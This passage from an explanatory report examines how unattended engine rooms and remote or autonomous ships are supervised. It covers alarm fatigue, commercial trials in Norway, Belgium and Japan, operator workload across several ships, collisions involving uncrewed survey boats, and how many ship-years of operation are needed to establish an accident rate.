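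| Bilge wells, which collect leaking water, can hold the normal drainage of an unattended period | More time is available |
| Designers place the controls of sea valves according to how long people need to reach and operate them in a flood | The walk fits the available time |
| Loss of power to the alarm system sets off its own alarm | A silent failure becomes a noticeable one |

The engineers also test the alarms regularly. On-demand supervision of the engine depends on these periodic tests, because an alarm can fail silently. According to DNV's *Unattended machinery spaces*, surveyors can't test every sensor and alarm at the annual survey, so they rely partly on the crew's test records. If the crew tests an alarm every 30 days and it fails at a random moment, it will have been out of order for 15 days on average when they find out.

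#### How well it has worked

Munro and Haynes (1985), in *Some Marine Machinery Failures and Their Causes*, wrote from long experience at Lloyd's Register that ships were operating efficiently with nobody in the engine room to see, hear or smell a fault. They warned against complacency because engineers will always take some time to arrive after a fire alarm. Their judgement is informed, but neither they nor Gray compared accident rates in manned and unattended engine rooms. The long use of unattended engine rooms shows that they are workable, but it is much weaker evidence that they are as safe as manned ones.

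A fire on the Antarctic supply ship *Aurora Australis* in January 1999 shows why the delay can matter. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), a non-critical engine-room alarm sounded at 06:14, followed by a fire alarm. The duty engineer met thick smoke in the engine room but reached the control room and shut off the fuel pumps and ventilation fans. If the smoke had been a little worse, even a trained engineer might not have reached the controls.

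DNV's *Engine room fires* blames large fires on incorrect or late crew response, and advises crews not to lose time looking for the chief engineer or waiting for the master's permission. It doesn't single out unattended engine rooms, and having someone present doesn't guarantee a prompt response. In one of Munro and Haynes's cases, the crew heard a tapping noise from the engine during a normal passage. A nut was working loose, but nobody stopped the engine. The noise grew until the engineer on watch telephoned the chief engineer, who was on his way down the ladders when the engine exploded and killed him.

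Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) draws on an analysis of about 40 million events from 11 ships. On ships with unattended engine rooms, alarms interrupted about 63 per cent of rest periods between 10 pm and 6 am. An engineer who gets up for a trivial alarm most nights will be more tired, and perhaps slower, when a serious one comes.

Crews get used to nuisance alarms. During one cruise ship's departure, the watchkeeper silenced 34 of 42 observed alarms as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical. Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* adds that some crews physically bypass alarm circuits. This is especially harmful to on-demand supervision, because the supervisor is not alerted to a fault that the machinery has detected.

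Some of the alarm load is fairly easy to reduce. The ten most frequent alarms made up nearly 39 per cent of it on average, and on one large cruise ship, work on the most troublesome alarms cut the total number by 21 per cent in the first week. In January 2026, Alasdair Wishart of IMarEST also asked IMO for performance standards specific to engine-room alarms, according to Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards*.

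### Why a bridge is harder to leave than an engine room

Gray calls the officer on the bridge the sole watchkeeper while the engineers are away from the engine room, and lists control of the engine from the bridge among the essential safety features. An engineer on call at night therefore has a colleague awake on the bridge who hears the important alarms and can slow the ship. If the bridge officer is also on call, the engineer no longer has that backup.

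Engines are also easier to monitor than navigation. A bearing that runs hot or a pump that loses pressure crosses a known limit, and a cheap sensor can raise the alarm. A dangerous course may look normal in the navigation system's own data. Much of the danger also comes from outside the ship. Rødseth and colleagues note that automation can model weather and obstacles, but generally can't predict what the person steering another ship will do in a complicated situation. The automation's deadline therefore depends partly on a guess about what that person will do.

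A standby generator can automatically replace a failed one within seconds, and the ship carries on. A bad decision about a ferry has no equivalent backup unless the ship has a second system that independently detects other vessels and chooses how to respond. An automatic shutdown protects the machinery but can leave the ship without propulsion, as happened on the *Viking Sky*.

The habit of limiting unattended operation to conditions that leave enough time to act does carry over. *Learning to Swim* describes B ZERO, a project that aimed to let the bridge go unwatched for eight hours while the crew remains on board. If the officer sleeps during those hours, the 20-minute response time that Rødseth and colleagues suggest is a reasonable planning figure. The ship needs another 4 minutes to respond, so the alarm must come 24 minutes before a collision. The system must therefore detect a ship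 closing at 30 knots from 12 nautical miles away, and a drifting fishing boat from nearly 5 if the cargo ship is making 12 knots.

Rødseth and Wennersberg think 20 minutes' warning may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. A large ship should show up at 12 miles in those conditions, but a small wooden boat may not show up even at 5. The same radar would wake the officer, so if it missed the boat, the bridge would stay empty as the ship approached.

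## How remote and autonomous vessels in service are supervised

Companies in Norway, Belgium and Japan now run remote or autonomous vessels commercially, and each divides the work between ship and shore differently. Most of these vessels still carry crews, but some, including the Norwegian survey vessel Reach Remote 1, sail with nobody on board.

| Vessels | On board | Ashore | Ships per person ashore |
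|---|---|---|---|
| *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese* (Norway, cargo) | Bridge crew | Chief engineer | Three |
| Reach Remote 1 (Norway, survey) | Nobody | Navigators and survey staff | Not published in its operator's announcements |
| *Walcheren* (Belgium, inland tanker) | One skipper and one sailor | Operator who steers for four hours | Presumably one while steering |
| Four MEGURI2040 ships (Japan, cargo and passengers) | Crew | Two support centres | Several per centre |

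### One chief engineer for three Norwegian ships

*Yara Birkeland* is an electric container ship, and the vessels *Marit* and *Therese* carry goods for the grocery company ASKO. Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning* reports that, about a year and a half after *Yara Birkeland* entered service, its project manager hoped it would sail without a crew within two years. The crew has shrunk more slowly than hoped. Kongsberg, which supplies the technology, describes a reduction from five people to three, with two planned once the technician moves ashore. Ship Technology reports that the crew of an ASKO vessel went from six to three in a year and a half.

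The chief engineer was the first to move ashore. Kongsberg Maritime points out that this job already consists largely of monitoring automated systems. DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority oversaw a test period. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the remote centre received approval for one ship in July 2025 and two ships per operator that October. A trial with three ships began in February 2026.

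By mid-2026 all three ships were sailing without a chief engineer on board, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. *Marit* had two people aboard, who could take control if necessary. The project's next goal is approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

On the first three-ship shift, the technician Kenneth Vestly had alarms, camera images and drawings of each ship, and he talked to the bridge teams. He told Workboat365 that the arrangement works because of this dialogue. The trial is therefore good evidence about an engineer who can ask colleagues on each ship, but weaker evidence about one who supervises three uncrewed ships.

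The ships also show why it makes sense to rate each function separately. Under the ABS matrix, propulsion would be rated High if the engineer ashore were its only designated operator, while navigation on the same ship would be rated Low if an officer on the bridge monitored it continuously.

### A survey vessel with nobody on board

Reach Remote 1 is 24 metres long and inspects the seabed and offshore gas equipment. When it began work in April 2025, a support vessel accompanied it so that people could watch it directly while operators ashore controlled it. In October the Norwegian Maritime Authority allowed it to sail alone, with technical validation from DNV, according to Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025). Kongsberg Maritime reports that the authority had first required extensive reporting and risk assessments.

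Reach Subsea, the operator, regards the permit as confirmation that safety and situation awareness are at least as good as on a crewed vessel. The permit shows that the authority found the arrangement acceptable, but nobody could have measured the rate of serious accidents from about six months of escorted work.

The UK let the vessel into its waters in 2026 by accepting the Norwegian certification. According to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026), the Norwegian approval followed IMO principles close to the UK's own guidance, so there was no need to repeat the checks. The two countries' approvals therefore rest largely on the same evidence.

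It is less clear how closely anyone has to watch the vessel. The British agency calls it "fully autonomous", but Reach Subsea describes it as remotely controlled, which would need more constant attention. Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, remotely navigates Reach Remote 1 and its sister vessel, according to Riviera's *USVs shape the future of subsea surveys*.

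Kongsberg Maritime reports that, during service at sea, seagulls nested on the satellite antennas and occasionally disrupted the connection. A risk assessment could easily miss this problem, which a crew member could have addressed by moving the nest.

The operators are also trying to recover some of what an engineer would hear on board. According to the Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Uncrewed maritime operations accelerating rapidly across Norwegian ocean technology sector*, Reach Subsea and Squarehead Technology have installed acoustic sensors in the machinery space. Software checks for abnormal sounds and sends the results to the centre ashore.

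### A tanker whose skipper sleeps while someone ashore steers

Inland shipping companies in Belgium use remote control mainly to cope with a shortage of skippers. In January, HGK (2026), a German shipping group, announced a one-year Flemish test permit for the chemical tanker *Walcheren* on the waterways east of Antwerp. The tanker normally needs two skippers to sail 18 hours a day, but under the permit it needs one skipper and one sailor. A qualified operator ashore steers for four hours while the skipper rests, and the sailor monitors the ship from the wheelhouse.

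The operator ashore replaces a skipper for part of the day, but a sailor on board still watches the river and can wake the skipper. HGK does not say whether the sailor could steer the tanker out of trouble in the meantime, which matters a great deal on a narrow waterway. ABS would rate the arrangement Low if the sailor counted as a backup operator who supervises continuously, because its matrix does not include the backup's qualifications.

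HGK reached this stage after earlier test phases, and it is still testing in the Netherlands and Germany, where the full crew requirement applies. Under a Flemish draft decree published by the European Commission, applicants must show that their technology takes account of other waterway users without endangering them, that the communication networks are secure, and that the equipment on board allows a suitable response to an emergency.

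Seafar, a company in Antwerp, has the largest published record of remote inland navigation. In *Beyond Technology*, Kia (2026) reports that it has more than 25,000 operating hours and equipment on more than 55 vessels. That averages about 450 hours per vessel, or 19 days of continuous operation. Kia also describes a shift from operators handling a single vessel to handling several, and lists the lack of a regulatory framework for remote centres among the obstacles.

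### Japanese ships that can leave the bridge empty

The Nippon Foundation, a grant-making body, leads and largely funds the Japanese programme MEGURI2040. The programme's four ships are the 500-passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, the container ships *Genbu* and *Mikage*, and *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, which carries farm produce through waters with thick fog and many fishing boats. All four had passed the transport ministry's inspection by the end of March 2026, according to the foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026).

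The Nippon Foundation compares the ships to "Level 4" cars, which drive themselves within set limits, but the ships still have crews. On the ferry, experienced crew can manually override the system, according to the foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*.

NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026) describes two inspections. The first takes place at the design stage, before the equipment goes aboard. A ship that passes may use the system only with human involvement in every task. After the second, the crew may run the ship as an autonomous vessel without the system's developers on board. The ferry passed the first in July 2025 and the second in December.

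Satoru Kuwahara, the project's director, told NYK that the idea is a ship with an unmanned bridge and a crew still aboard to step in when traffic is heavy or the system becomes unstable. In ABS terms, navigation would be OP3 in quiet water and closer to OP1 in busy water.

Kuwahara also expects smaller crews. A coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons normally has six people for the navigation watch, working three shifts of two. If the system replaced one of the two watchkeepers on each shift, three people would be enough. If the remaining officer watched continuously, the ship would be OP1 both before and after the change, even though it would have one person on watch instead of two. The plan also moves the chief engineer to a centre ashore, as in Norway.

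There are two such centres, one permanent and one that a vehicle can tow to safety in a disaster. They monitor the ships, plan voyages and detect anomalies, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026). For now they add to the supervision on board, and this extra supervision would earn no credit in the ABS matrix.

### Removing one backup at a time

In each country, the authorities let the company try the new arrangement with a backup still in place: a bridge crew on the Norwegian cargo ships, an escort for Reach Remote 1, the full number of skippers in the earlier inland trials, and the developers on the Japanese ferry.

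Testing a vessel with an escort crew as backup is a sensible way to limit the danger, and it can reveal problems such as a confusing display or a weak connection. But the vessel can look safer during the trial than it will be once the escort leaves. Suppose the escort crew radios the remote operator about a fishing boat three times in six months, and the trial ends without a collision. Without those calls, the operator might have missed all three boats. To judge the risk of operating without an escort, the authority needs to know how often the escort helped and whether the operator had already seen the danger.

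In their announcements, the companies do not report how often the backup stepped in or why, although the authorities may have this information. Publishing it would be more informative than stating that a trial succeeded.

### How many ships one person supervises

The location and nominal frequency of supervision do not show how much of a person's attention each ship gets. When the Norwegian centre went from one ship to two and then three, its engineer still worked remotely, and each ship could have kept the same ABS supervision level. But the centre needed a new approval before each operator could take on a second ship, so the authorities evidently thought the number of ships mattered.

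Continuous supervision can become periodic in practice when one operator watches several ships. If the operator looks at each ship for one minute in turn, each ship goes unwatched for two minutes at a time with three ships and nine minutes with ten. Nine minutes is longer than the eight available in the earlier example of two ships closing at 30 knots. In the Norwegian ferry experiment, when there was no warning, nobody watching three ferries took over within 20 seconds.

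On-demand supervision has a different limit, because two ships may need attention at once. In the system that Kongsberg Maritime and SINTEF demonstrated in the Oslofjord in 2026, the screens normally show only the most critical information about each ship. When one ship has a problem, the crew ashore gets an alert and the full display for that ship. If several ships have problems, another remote crew takes over responsibility.

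That second crew has to be available, and how often it would be needed depends strongly on the number of ships. Suppose each ship needs help 1 per cent of the time, at random and independently of the others.

| Ships per operator | Share of time when at least two need help | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 37 |
| 20 | 1.7% | 148 |

Increasing the fleet from three ships to twenty, about sevenfold, increases the overlap more than fiftyfold. The real overlap would probably be larger, because a storm or a communications failure can affect many ships at once.

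The number of ships one person can acceptably supervise also depends on the job and the phase of the voyage. Engines are easier to monitor than traffic, so even if one engineer can supervise three ships, one navigator may not be able to. Three ships in open water may need less attention than one entering port.

Published figures often give the number of ships per company or per centre, which is a poor measure of each operator's workload. *UK Government starts investigating CTV autonomous vessel collision* (Riviera, 2025) reports that the survey company XOCEAN has a fleet of 31 uncrewed vessels. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026) describes a centre that oversees several of Ocean Infinity's vessels at once. From these reports alone, either company could have one operator per vessel or one for ten.

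### What went wrong in the known accidents

The best-documented accidents involve small uncrewed boats, and most of the accounts do not make the distance between boat and operator the main cause.

#### A poor watch on Lake Erie

On 10 August 2024, a motor yacht ran over a 16-foot uncrewed boat that was collecting water samples on Lake Erie for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The uncrewed boat was a total loss, and the yacht needed $100,000 in repairs, according to *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026).

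The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the uncrewed boat in a Lake Erie collision was hard to detect and not properly monitored (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). The board issued six recommendations and noted that no standard covers how visible such boats must be or how they should avoid collisions.

This is the clearest case in which weak supervision contributed to an accident. The finding concerns the quality of the watch, which the supervisors could have improved without going aboard. Even a good watch might not have prevented the accident, because a small sampling boat may be unable to get out of a fast yacht's way.

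#### A collision in a British wind farm

On 19 September 2025 *Iceni Legend*, a 22-metre boat that carries technicians to wind turbines, hit XOCEAN's 4.6-metre survey vessel X18 off the east coast of England. X18 sank. *Iceni Legend*, with three people aboard, took on water but reached port. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) does not give a cause yet. Investigators have looked at the conditions that day, how visible the vessels were to each other, communication between them, and the regulations.

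CHIRP, a confidential reporting scheme, has analysed a very similar collision, probably the same one, in *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*. The crew transfer vessel was heading into bright reflected sunlight, and its crew did not see the low survey vessel. CHIRP thinks the crew relied too much on their eyes and too little on radar and the survey vessel's position broadcasts.

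If that is right, the watch on board failed. But CHIRP does not discuss what the survey vessel's operator saw or did, and an operator who noticed the approaching boat might have radioed it or moved the vessel away. The final official report may reach a different conclusion.

#### The US Navy's drone-boat tests

In July 2025 an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second autonomous boat hit the stalled one and jumped over its deck. Reuters obtained and verified videos of the collision. In an earlier test, on 23 June, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain from the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* was the first account of that accident.

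A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The collision is well established, but the Navy declined to comment, so its cause has not been officially confirmed.

More frequent checks would probably not have prevented the July collision, since officials already knew that the first boat had stalled. A rule that stops all other boats when one breaks down might have prevented it. In June, people were in a boat at the other end of the tow line, and being close put one of them in danger.

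#### Bad weather and a crowded harbour

Some accidents start with a decision that more monitoring would not correct. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes an uncrewed survey vessel that capsized on its way home after commercial pressure had extended its mission. The marine team had warned about the worsening weather. The operators had the information they needed, and the failure was procedural.

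A crewed support vessel nearby did not prevent a near miss in a harbour either. CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts* describes an uncrewed vessel and its support vessel leaving a fuel jetty as many sailing boats came in. Neither vessel had room to manoeuvre safely. Leaving at a quieter time would have helped more than changing where the supervisor was.

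### Why there is no accident rate yet

These accidents cannot show which supervision arrangement is safest, because nobody has published how many hours comparable vessels spent under each arrangement without an accident. Official investigators cover serious accidents, but many near misses become known only if someone volunteers a report. Most accounts of successful operations come from companies that want to sell or expand them.

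The vessels in service also operate in favourable conditions. The Norwegian and Japanese ships keep to fixed routes that their crews know well, and people on board can correct a mistake before it becomes an accident. A ship may also be under autonomous control for only part of its time in service. According to JST, Japan's science and technology agency, the operator of *Olympia Dream Seto* said it would make full use of the autonomous functions once the crew knew the system better.

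Even perfect records would need far more exposure. If accidents happen at random at a rate of r per ship-year, the chance of having none in T ship-years is:

chance of no accidents = e^(−rT)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. A fleet would therefore need about 3 ÷ r ship-years without an accident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its accident rate is below r.

A fair value for r would come from crewed ships of similar size on similar routes. The table uses assumed values instead.

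| Assumed accident rate of crewed ships | Accident-free ship-years needed to show a lower rate | Ship-years needed for a good chance of ruling out a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 ship-years | 30 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 ship-years | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 ship-years | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The last column gives the exposure for a test that allows some accidents. An accident-free record is too strict a test of equal safety, because a fleet exactly as safe as crewed ships would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing the exposure in the middle column without an accident. A more realistic test is whether the record rules out an accident rate twice that of crewed ships. With the exposure in the last column, an equally safe fleet would pass that test about four times in five.

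Seafar's 25,000 hours amount to about 2.9 ship-years of continuous operation. Even if Seafar had no serious accidents in that time, the record would rule out only rates above roughly one serious accident per ship-year. Seafar would need about a hundred times as many hours to show that its rate is below the middle rate in the table.

The required exposure applies to each arrangement separately. A company cannot use hours with a sailor in the wheelhouse to establish that an uncrewed barge is safe, or hours with one ship per operator to establish that five per operator is safe. Companies could pool their records, but only if they record the number of ships per operator and how often people actually check the ships.

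Less serious events would provide evidence much sooner than accidents. If remote operators miss one developing danger in every hundred hours and a standby crew catches it, 25,000 hours would contain about 250 such cases. Companies could compare the rate of such cases at different hours of the watch and with different numbers of ships.
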